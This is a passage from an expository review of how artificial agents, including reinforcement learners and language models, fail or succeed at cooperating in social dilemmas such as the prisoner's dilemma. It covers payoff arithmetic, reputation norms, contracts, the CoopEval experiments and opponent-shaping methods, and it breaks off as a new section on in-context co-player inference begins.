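# Can internal motives make selfishly rewarded artificial agents cooperate?

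## Why agents that maximise their own reward fail to cooperate

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a bidding program in an online auction or a language model that negotiates a price for a customer. Designers usually express the goal as a number for the agent to maximise. This works well when an agent acts alone. When several agents affect one another's results, each can pursue its own number competently and all of them can still end up worse off than they needed to be. Economists and biologists first studied such cases in people and animals, and computer scientists followed when they began to build programs that deal with other programs.

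One proposed remedy gives the agents motives, such as concern for others, guilt or empathy, that weigh against the selfish reward when an agent chooses. Whether it can work depends on where the failure comes from, and to find that we need to distinguish an agent's utility from its material payoff. Its utility is the quantity that its choices maximise. Its material payoff is what the environment or the rules of the game give it, such as points, money, or apples in a simulated orchard. A selfish agent is one whose utility consists only of its own material payoff. Economists call the human version homo economicus, and Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018), in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, observe that several ways of modelling how autonomous machines behave already rest on the same principle of utility maximisation.

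### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes as follows. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, with enough evidence to imprison each for one year. If only one testifies against the other, he goes free and his partner serves three years. If both testify, both serve two. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years, when they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

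Game theorists replace the years in prison with points. The table below shows the points that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, and many later experimenters have kept them. The first number in each cell is agent A's points, and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

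Suppose A is selfish. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it gains 2 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it gains 1 by defecting. B has no other moves, so A can decide to defect without knowing anything about B.

Defecting is still the better choice for A when it is unsure what B will do. Suppose A believes B will cooperate with probability p. A then expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is always at least 1 and is largest when A is certain that B will cooperate. In this game, the more a selfish agent trusts the other to cooperate, the more expected reward it gives up by cooperating itself.

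Defection is the dominant action for both agents, meaning that it earns more than any alternative, whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If both agents cooperate, either could raise its reward from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, it could raise its reward from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, an agent that switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0.

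Both agents would nevertheless prefer 3 each to 1 each. The game is therefore a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate. Taking turns at exploiting each other would average only 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate would not help unless there were a penalty for breaking the promise, because the payoffs would be unchanged and a selfish agent would still gain by not cooperating.

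### What a learning agent does in the same game

An agent that learns by experience might do better than one that deduces its choice from a payoff table, because it could discover from its own rewards that outcomes worth 3 are better than outcomes worth 1.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Q-learning, one of its standard methods, keeps a running estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. In the simplest version the agent has no memory of earlier moves, so that every round looks the same to it; hence the name "one-state" Q-learning. After each round it revises the estimate for the action it has just played:

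Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r

Here r is the latest reward and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and r. With α = 0.25, an old estimate of 1 and a reward of 5, the new estimate is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The estimate for the action not played does not change.

The agent also needs a rule for choosing between the actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, it mostly plays the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random to keep gathering information about both.

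Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, worked out what happens when two such learners interact. They set α to 1, so each action's estimate equals the last reward it produced, which makes the process easy to follow by hand. Suppose both agents start by cooperating, with an estimate of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection. In round 2, agent A randomly tries defection.

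| Round | A's move | B's move | Rewards (A, B) | A's estimates afterwards (cooperate / defect) | B's estimates afterwards (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| 2 | defect (random) | cooperate | 5, 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| 3 | defect | defect | 1, 1 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 4 | cooperate | defect | 0, 5 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 5 |
| 5 | defect | defect | 1, 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

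A receives 5 for its stray defection and B receives 0 for cooperating, so both defect in round 3. Each then receives 1. A's estimate for cooperation is still 3 from earlier mutual cooperation, so A cooperates again in round 4. B defects again, and A's estimate for cooperation drops to 0. From round 5 on, both agents rate defection at 1 and cooperation at 0, so both keep defecting.

A single random move was enough to end cooperation. To restart it, both agents must try cooperating in the same round, because an agent that tries it alone gets 0 and learns again to defect. When each agent moves at random with probability ε = 0.1, one agent alone departs from its usual move about once in 10 rounds, and both do so together about once in 400. With ε = 0.01, the figures are once in 100 and once in 40,000. The less the agents experiment, the rarer joint departures become relative to lone ones. Waltman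 and Kaymak prove that as ε approaches zero, the learners end in mutual defection for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

Cooperation takes longer to break down when the agents learn more slowly. With α = 0.25, A's first stray defection against a cooperating B raises its estimate for defection from 1 to 2. This is still below its estimate of 3 for cooperation, so A returns to cooperating. The estimate for defection stays at 2 in the meantime, because A updates only the estimate for the action it takes. A second stray defection raises it to 2.75 and a third to 3.31, after which A prefers to defect. Four rewards of zero in a row then lower B's estimate for cooperation from 3 to 0.95, and B defects as well.

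There is a general reason for these numbers. If both agents stop changing, each faces a fixed opponent, to which Q-learning finds the best reply. Two agents that each play a best reply to the other are in equilibrium, and for agents without memory the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014) report in *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that memoryless learners did not reach mutual cooperation when Sandholm and Crites ran the experiment in 1996.

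The argument is conditional, however, and there are exceptions. Waltman and Kaymak also studied Boltzmann exploration, a rule under which an agent tries the worse-looking action less often the further its estimated value falls below the other's. The agents then leave mutual cooperation when one of them tries the action whose estimate is 2 lower (1 rather than 3). They leave mutual defection only when both simultaneously try an action whose estimate is 1 lower. These events are about equally improbable, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 lie exactly on the boundary between cooperation and defection in Waltman and Kaymak's theorem. In the limit, the agents cooperate a third of the time. They settle on cooperating if the reward for mutual cooperation is slightly above 3, and on defecting if it is slightly below.

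Even ε-greedy learners can cooperate when mutual cooperation pays well. In Waltman and Kaymak's simulations with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.05, 48 of 50 pairs were cooperating after 500,000 rounds. No pairs were cooperating when the learning rate was 1, or at any learning rate they tried when the payoffs were 10, 6, 2 and 0. Moriyama and colleagues held three of the payoffs at 100, 1 and 0 and varied the reward for mutual cooperation. The agents cooperated with each other in about 1 per cent of rounds when this reward was 10 and in about 73 per cent when it was 99.

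*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) traces the mechanism, which should not reassure a designer. Two ε-greedy learners each choose whether to contribute to a shared pool that grows and is then split equally. When the pool grows fast enough, the learners fall into cycles. While both are cooperating, an occasional defection looks more rewarding, and both agents switch to defection at almost the same time. Because they now defect every round, their estimate of the reward for defection falls quickly, while their estimate for cooperation, which they rarely update, stays where it was when both were cooperating. Both then return to cooperation. Agent A makes the same move in round 4 of the table, but here both agents make it together.

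This kind of cooperation depends on an estimation error. Banchio and Mantegazza show that it disappears when algorithms update the estimates of all their actions at the same speed. These algorithms avoid the cycles and learn to play only undominated strategies, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means defection. However, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners with memory can learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov in self-play. Pavlov repeats a move after a high payoff and switches after a low one, so an agent has to remember the last round to play it.

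The problem also appears in systems more complex than tiny programs with two numbers in memory. According to *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), independent learners also converge on defection in sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating means learning a course of action in a simulated world rather than making a single choice. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested language models, which start with cooperative habits from their earlier training. They disguised a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by removing its name and labelling the moves A and B, added two games about dividing items, and trained several open models by ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent on its own reward. In all three games, average rewards converged to the level that greedy play brings. The training had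 eroded the models' initial cooperation, even though nobody had set out to make them greedy.

### What the environment pays and what the agent maximises

The arguments from dominance and from learning both use "payoff" to mean both the game's rewards (5, 3, 1 and 0) and the quantity the agent maximises. For a selfish agent the two are the same by definition, which is easy to mistake for a law of rational choice.

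Game theorists often intend the numbers in a Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table as utilities, which already count everything an agent cares about. A motive for cooperation then cannot be added afterwards, because the numbers would already reflect it, and with different numbers the game might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the numbers are material payoffs, the argument for defection must also assume that the agent wants nothing except its own points. Maximising utility does not require this, because an agent that loses utility when it exploits a partner, or gains some when the partner does well, can maximise its utility by cooperating.

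In *Evolving Subjective Utilities*, Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2011) built a Q-learning agent that learns from a subjective utility instead of the objective reward its environment gives. What they call an emotional mechanism inside the agent converts the reward into this utility, which replaces r in the otherwise standard Q-learning update. Their original mechanism adds a bonus when both agents have cooperated and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged.

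In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with α = 0.25, the bonus must be at least 1 unit of utility for cooperation to be able to continue after a single chance round. After a long spell of mutual defection, a learner that counts only immediate rewards has an estimate of 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. If both agents then happen to cooperate in the same round, the material payoff alone raises the estimate for cooperation to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so both go back to defecting. Adding a bonus of 1 to the environment's unchanged reward of 3 raises the estimate to 0.25 × 4 = 1, equal to the estimate for defection.

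A bonus of that size helps the learners cooperate, but the dilemma remains even when utility includes the bonus. Mutual cooperation is now worth 4 to each agent, and defecting on a cooperator is still worth 5, so an agent that reasoned from the payoff table would still defect. Only a bonus above 2 makes cooperation the best choice for an agent that expects the other to cooperate. A motive can therefore influence learning or change which choice is best, but the second requires a stronger motive.

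### Three ways out

Designers have been giving agents extra mechanisms to encourage cooperation for decades. Yu, Zhang and Ren (2013), in *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas*, start from the premise that "without extra mechanisms or assumptions" plain multi-agent learning ends in mutual defection. The exceptions above show that this is too sweeping, but it does describe the usual result. They add emotions, computed from an agent's wellbeing and the fairness of the outcome, which serve as rewards for learning. Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learner a mood, and present it as a way to reach cooperation without punishments or other external incentives. As early as 1997, Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell, in *Agents with Moral Sentiments in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Exercise*, compared agents with moral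 sentiments to "rational fools", agents that take the largest immediate gain and do worse later as a result.

The standing worry about all such additions is that they are ad hoc, included only because they produce cooperation in the case at hand. Moriyama and colleagues raised this worry about their own bonus in 2011. They wrote that they had designed it by hand to force cooperation and that it seemed "slightly unnatural", so they went on to ask whether such a mechanism could evolve. A device fitted to one game may not work in another. It also explains little, because if a programmer gives agents extra reward for cooperating and they cooperate, nobody has learned much about why agents cooperate. The same objection can apply to a penalty for defectors or a specially designed learning rule as well as to an emotion, so it does not by itself favour any one approach.

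The three approaches differ in whether they change the rules, the agents' reasoning or their motives. The first keeps the agents selfish and changes the game's payoffs or the actions it allows until cooperation is in each agent's own interest. The second also keeps the agents selfish, but leaves the payoffs as they are and builds agents that foresee how others will respond to their actions. The third leaves the material payoffs alone and gives each agent a utility that includes more than its own share of them, so that maximising this utility leads it to cooperate.

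## The first position: keep the agents selfish and change the rules

A selfish agent defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting gives it a higher payoff. Changing the consequences of defecting can therefore make the agent cooperate without changing its utility. Courts, deposits and customer reviews do this for people. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such mechanisms for artificial agents: repeated play, reputation, a mediator to whom players may delegate their move, and binding contracts. Under the right conditions, each makes cooperation an equilibrium among selfish agents.

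### Repeated play

Suppose two agents play the 5, 3, 1, 0 game repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability δ. Both follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger, which is to cooperate until either agent defects and then defect forever.

An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in this round, 3 in the next with probability δ, 3 in the one after that with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 5 now and at most 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

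3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so cooperation holds when δ is at least 1/2. When δ is exactly 1/2, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. When δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9.

The threat is credible because once somebody has defected, each agent expects the other to defect in every later round and can do no better than defect too. But the threat depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, since no retaliation could follow. Defecting in the round before would then bring no extra punishment, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

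Repetition is many game theorists' standard explanation of why people cooperate, but Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, doubt that it is enough. They point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Even in repeated games, cooperation is not the only equilibrium. If A expects B to defect in every round whatever A does, A only loses by cooperating, so permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium even when δ is 0.99. Many outcomes between permanent mutual defection and full cooperation are also equilibria, and the theory does not specify which one an agent should play. Cooperation can also be fragile. In a model they cite, news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everybody to nobody.

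### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice cannot retaliate against a defector themselves, but its later partners can if they can see its past actions. In a simple version, every agent starts out labeled "good" and permanently loses the label if it defects against a good partner. The others cooperate with good agents and defect against bad ones. An agent without the label can get at most 1 in any later round, so the calculation is the same as for permanent retaliation. The threshold for δ is again 1/2, where δ is now the chance of another round with any partner.

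The labels work only if they distinguish punishment from exploitation. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) simulated 500 selfish Q-learners that met random partners in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each learner could see its own and its partner's reputations, which a central system updated according to a fixed norm.

| Norm | Who gets a good reputation | Where the learners ended up |
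|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | agents that cooperate with good partners or defect against bad ones | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | all agents except those that defect against good partners | cooperation |
| Image Score | agents that cooperate with anybody | mutual defection |
| Shunning | agents that cooperate with good partners | mutual defection |

Under Image Score, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own reputation. Under Shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does. The two norms that succeeded let an agent defect against a bad partner without penalty. Even then, success depended on enough learners starting to treat good and bad partners differently, after which the rest quickly followed.

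These were the same kind of learners that usually end up defecting against each other when they play without reputations. Chiva Gil thinks the method's main advantage is that nobody has to control the agents' rewards. The system publishes information, and selfish agents use it because doing so increases their own rewards. However, the simulation assumes a single central authority that observes every move perfectly. An agent that could return under a new name would escape its record, and the population could protect itself only by distrusting every newcomer, including honest ones.

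### A mediator

A mediator is a third party with a published plan for playing on behalf of agents that delegate their move to it. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that agent. Each agent remains free to choose its own move instead. The mediator works in a single encounter and needs no record of the past. The table gives A's payoff in each case.

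| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A gets at least as much by delegating as by doing anything else, whatever B does, and strictly more if B delegates too. A selfish agent that can read the table therefore has a good reason to delegate even if it knows nothing about B. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if B defects without delegating, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. But an agent risks nothing by switching from defection to delegation, whereas in repeated play the first agent to try cooperating with a defector loses a point.

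The agents have to trust the mediator instead of each other. Somebody must run it, and it needs the power to make a move that neither agent can undo.

### Binding contracts

A contract attaches payments to actions before the agents choose. Suppose it fines each agent F for defecting. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − F by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − F by defecting. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant when F is above 2, meaning A does better by cooperating whatever B does. At exactly 2, A's two actions tie if B cooperates. With a smaller fine of 1.5, A does better by defecting on a cooperator (3.5 against 3) and by cooperating with a defector (0 against −0.5), so each agent wants to do the opposite of the other.

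The money can also stay between the two agents. If a defector must pay F to a partner that cooperated, the threshold is again 2. When both cooperate, nobody pays anything and each keeps its 3. (With a guilt cost, an agent imposes a similar fine on itself.)

It might seem that agents could do all this without a common contract, simply by making promises. Suppose each binds itself to pay the other 2 if the other cooperates. If both make the promise, cooperating is at least as good as defecting for each of them, whatever the other does. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed why selfish agents will not settle on these promises. Suppose that A promises B only 1.1 for cooperating, and B promises nothing. The payoffs become:

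| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1.9, 4.1 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by defecting, whatever B does. B can see this, and against a defector B now gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. A pays B 1.1 and defects, which leaves A with 3.9 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. If B has made a promise too, A can cancel it by promising to hand back whatever B pays, and B can do the same to A. Each agent can thus secure almost 4, but no outcome gives the pair more than 6 in total, so at least one of them will always want to change its promises, and no fixed pair of promises leads to mutual cooperation in equilibrium.

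The difficulty comes from promises that take effect without the other agent's consent. If a contract binds only when both agents accept it, an agent that insists on terms in its own favour may end up with no contract and a payoff of 1. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, analyse a version in which any player can vote to void all promises before play. They think this veto is unrealistic where promises are already binding, so they propose that agents instead commit to payments in small, capped steps and continue only while everyone agrees. With a cap of 0.5, A could not offer 1.1 in its first move, and B could end the talks and defect. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any outcome that maximises total payoff and leaves every agent better off than in the original equilibrium. They acknowledge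 that the proof does not guarantee that agents will reach such an outcome.

All of this assumes that somebody enforces the contract. Jackson and Wilkie mention courts, reputation and bonds held by a third party. A bond also partly addresses the worry about anonymous dealings. If an agent deposits 2 points before playing and forfeits them if it defects, the penalty works even if the agent is anonymous and never plays again. But the holder of the bond still has to find out who defected. If it notices only half of all defections, a defector fined 2 points loses 1 on average, so the fine must rise to 4 to keep the average loss at 2. The enforcer must also know what the agents agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) proposes written contracts between language-model agents as a record for the enforcer.

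Enforcement also costs money, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that comparisons of these mechanisms largely ignore this. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, mutual cooperation gives a pair 4 points more than mutual defection, so an arrangement that takes more than 4 points per encounter to run leaves the pair worse off than mutual defection would. A defender can answer that one court or platform serves many encounters. Fines that work also seldom have to be collected, but the monitoring has to continue even when everybody behaves.

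### CoopEval: the four devices with language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models use these devices. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points, and labelled the actions neutrally to make the models less likely to recognise a textbook game.

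The models played four social dilemmas. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who asked for less gains 2 and the other loses 2. In a public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

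For repeated play and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8 and the models could see the last three rounds. The threshold for permanent retaliation in this Prisoner's Dilemma is also 1/2. For mediators and contracts, every model proposed terms and voted, and then they played under the winning proposal. Each possible match-up ran three times, and the experiment included more than 50,000 decisions.

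Without any device, the models defected in all four games, most of them every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, rather than how often they cooperated. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

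| Device | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma only | All four games, after competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.41 | not computed |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | 0.36 | not computed |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In theory all four devices can sustain full cooperation, so the differences in their results come from the models. Reputation did worst. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, which is the reverse of what a reputation system needs. More information about the partner's earlier partners made the results slightly worse. Chiva Gil's learners saw a ready-made label, while the language models had to interpret raw records, which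 may explain some of the difference.

Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was enough. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and 81 per cent did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the gains were uneven. Under contracts, GPT-4o averaged 0.45 and the non-reasoning Gemini model averaged 1.14. Gemini would have earned less than that if every model had cooperated, so some of its points must have come at the expense of other models.

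The last column of the table comes from a simulation of competition. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that earned more than the rest. Without a device, competition pushed out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and payoffs fell even lower. With repeated play, a mediator or contracts, payoffs rose almost to the maximum, because the models that lost ground were those that used the device badly.

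This is the best evidence for the first position, because competition usually works against cooperation but favoured it here. It also weakens the objection that repeated play has bad equilibria, since the population moved away from mutual defection even though it was available throughout. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models. None of them had been trained against the devices, and Tewolde and colleagues leave open how an agent built for that purpose would fare.

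### Whether the devices are ad hoc

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem for all four devices, which gives defenders a good answer to the charge that such devices are made to fit one case. In any game with a finite number of players and actions, if every player prefers some other outcome to an equilibrium, each device can make the payoffs of the preferred outcome an equilibrium result. For repeated play and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough and the players can see enough of the past. The researchers also require that a device leave the agents free to act as they could before and add no payoff from outside, so a designer could not simply give agents 2 points for every act of cooperation.

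The rules are also public, so an agent's owner can read the terms of a contract, check that the fine is large enough, and rely on the contract without knowing how the other agent works. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" and contrast it with prompts or training that make a model more considerate. Those methods help only if the people who deploy the model choose to use them, and an owner who stands to gain from a selfish agent may well choose not to.

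The rules must still be fitted to the game. A fine of 2 suits the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 but would be too small if exploiting a cooperator earned 10. Defenders of this approach can reply that the rule for setting the fine is general (it must at least match the most an agent can gain by defecting), and that in CoopEval the models wrote their own workable terms. But those games had only a handful of actions, each with a known payoff. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) replaces such abstract games with a marketplace for several goods, where it also tests sanctions and judicial mechanisms against hostile agents. In the bargaining tasks of *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, language-model agents performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions, as buyers and sellers often are.

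Changing the rules also leaves the agents as selfish as they were. The same models achieved 80 per cent of the possible gain under contracts and 7 per cent without any device. Somebody therefore has to extend the rules to each new setting before the agents interact there.

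## The second position: keep the agents selfish and improve how they reason and learn

Contracts and reputation systems need somebody to run them wherever agents meet. Selfish agents would not need them if they could learn to cooperate on their own. Some researchers think selfish agents fail to cooperate mainly because they model one another badly. For example, a simple Q-learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner is also learning and changing its behavior.

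Accurate prediction is not enough to make selfish agents cooperate, however, because an agent earns a higher reward by defecting in a single Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the other does. Prediction can favour cooperation only if an agent can infer something about the other's choices from its own, either because the other will react later or because their choices are correlated.

### Predicting the partner's reply

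Suppose B plays tit for tat, copying A's previous move. If A defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. A selfish agent that predicts this will cooperate if the next round is more than two-thirds likely.

Learning how a partner will reply is harder when the partner is learning too. Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023), in *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied agents that keep a table of probabilities for what will happen next, given the last outcome and their own next move. The payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1. At first the agents consider every outcome equally likely, so defection looks better and both defect. They gradually learn that defecting brings more mutual defection, while their estimates for cooperating stay the same because they have not tried it. Eventually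 cooperation looks better and both switch to it. They waver until they learn that defecting after mutual cooperation also leads to mutual defection, and then they cooperate permanently.

This always works when the two agents are identical, because they switch to cooperation in the same round. If agent A learns faster than agent B, A tries cooperation while B is still defecting. A then gets the lowest payoff and becomes less willing to try again, while B gets the highest and becomes more willing to defect. Some pairs with unequal learning rates reach cooperation, but others stay in mutual defection. Demekas and colleagues found that more pairs succeeded when the agents chose partly at random.

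Because the identical agents always make the same move, each one has also learned that whenever it defects, its partner defects in the same round. This correlation holds only when the partner is a duplicate.

### The selfish algorithm

Mahmoodi, West and Gonzalez (2020), in *Selfish Algorithm and Emergence of Collective Intelligence*, tried to get cooperation from agents that do not model their partners at all. Each agent compares its latest payoff with its previous one, which it may have earned with somebody else. If the payoff went up, the agent becomes more inclined to repeat what it just did. The size of the change is

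200 × (latest payoff − previous payoff) / (latest payoff + previous payoff)

on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The same formula drives three mechanisms:

- **Learning** adjusts the agent's tendency to cooperate with a particular partner.
- **Trust** adjusts its tendency to adopt that partner's intended move in place of its own.
- **Connection** adjusts its tendency to choose that partner again.

The researchers simulated 20 agents, all of which began as defectors. Each agent received a reward of 1 when both cooperated. An agent that defected on a cooperator received between 1.1 and 1.9, and this reward was the temptation to defect. With learning alone, both agents cooperated in 76 per cent of encounters at the lowest temptation and 45 per cent at the highest. Adding connection raised these figures to 84 and 62 per cent. Adding trust instead raised mutual cooperation to about 90 per cent even at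 the highest temptation. Combining learning, connection and trust produced the most cooperation and made it depend least on the temptation. When the researchers turned half the agents into permanent defectors, the others learned to avoid them, and mutual cooperation settled at about 95 per cent of encounters.

Mahmoodi and colleagues claim that none of this relies on predefined reciprocity or on awareness of what others do or earn. The agents have no rule for returning favours, but each keeps a separate tendency for each partner, and in a run of a million encounters with random pairing, each of the 190 possible pairs meets more than 5,000 times. These are good conditions for reciprocity. The trust mechanism also gives an agent access to its partner's intended move, which the agent can use only to copy that move. If A copies B while B keeps to its own choice, both cooperate or both defect,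 so A cannot exploit B.

The payoffs also helped the agents cooperate. Mutual defection paid 0, the same as cooperating with a defector, so it never counted as an improvement. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent that got 0 in its last encounter and 1 from mutual defection in this one would raise its tendency to defect by 200, the largest possible change. When Mahmoodi and colleagues tested payoffs of up to 0.2 for mutual defection, cooperation fell, except in the versions with trust.

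### Shaping what the partner learns

An agent can also choose its behaviour partly to influence what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The partner here is a "naive" learner, meaning that it treats the agent's current strategy as fixed when it improves its own.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Let θ be the numbers that define A's strategy, such as its probability of cooperating after each outcome, and let φ be the same for B. V_A and V_B are their average payoffs. If B is naive, it takes a step of size α in the direction that raises its own payoff:

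φ′ = φ + α ∂V_B(θ, φ)/∂φ

A naive agent A adjusts θ to increase V_A(θ, φ). A LOLA agent adjusts θ to increase V_A(θ, φ′), so it accounts for the effect of its own strategy on B's next learning step.

This requires A to know how B learns, and A looks only one step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) explains how a later method, M-FOS, avoids these limits. M-FOS treats influencing the partner's learning as a separate, longer game, in which the agent can learn by trial and error which strategies bring it more reward over many of the partner's updates.

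Shaping does not necessarily lead to cooperation. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that extort cooperation from a partner. Here is one for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game:

| What happened in the last round | Probability that A cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| A cooperated, B defected | 0.1 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 0.6 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If B always defects, both end up with 1 per round. If B always cooperates, A cooperates three-quarters of the time, and in the long run A averages 3.5 and B averages 2.25. A selfish learner in B's place will therefore learn to cooperate, although A's long-run gain above 1 is always twice B's.

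If both agents use this strategy, each one's gain has to be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so they end in mutual defection. But either agent could get 2.25 by cooperating fully with the other, so each has a reason to cooperate more.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, observed this change in simulations. Their learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, and when two of these extorters trained against each other, they became cooperative. Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but not in groups of learning-aware agents alone. The naive learners are needed because agents can earn more reward by extorting them than by defecting.

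Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, wanted a shaping agent that needs no access to its opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule once it is in use. Using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they trained a neural network to produce the agent's learning rule instead of designing the rule by hand. In the initial training, 40 per cent of the runs were against a copy of the agent, 40 per cent against a naive learner, and the rest against partners that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected.

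They then tested the rule over 50 matches of 20 rounds each. When the shaping agent played a naive learner, both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the shaping agent in 16.4 per cent. To check that this came from shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent's strategy fixed in its final form from the first match. The learner then cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the changes in the agent's strategy over time had made the learner cooperate. When two copies of the shaping agent played each other, both were cooperating in 99.8 per cent of rounds by the end.

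The agent learned to cooperate with a copy of itself, but in that training Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs. Each agent is then credited with 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. Cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, so there is no dilemma. An agent whose utility counts its partner's payoff as much as its own is not selfish, even if, as a defender could say, the average is the right target for a rule that may end up on either side of the game.

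### Inferring the partner's strategy during play

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that most of this machinery is unnecessary. They claim to do without two assumptions made in earlier work: built-in beliefs about how the partner learns, and a division of agents into fast naive learners and slow agents that shape them.

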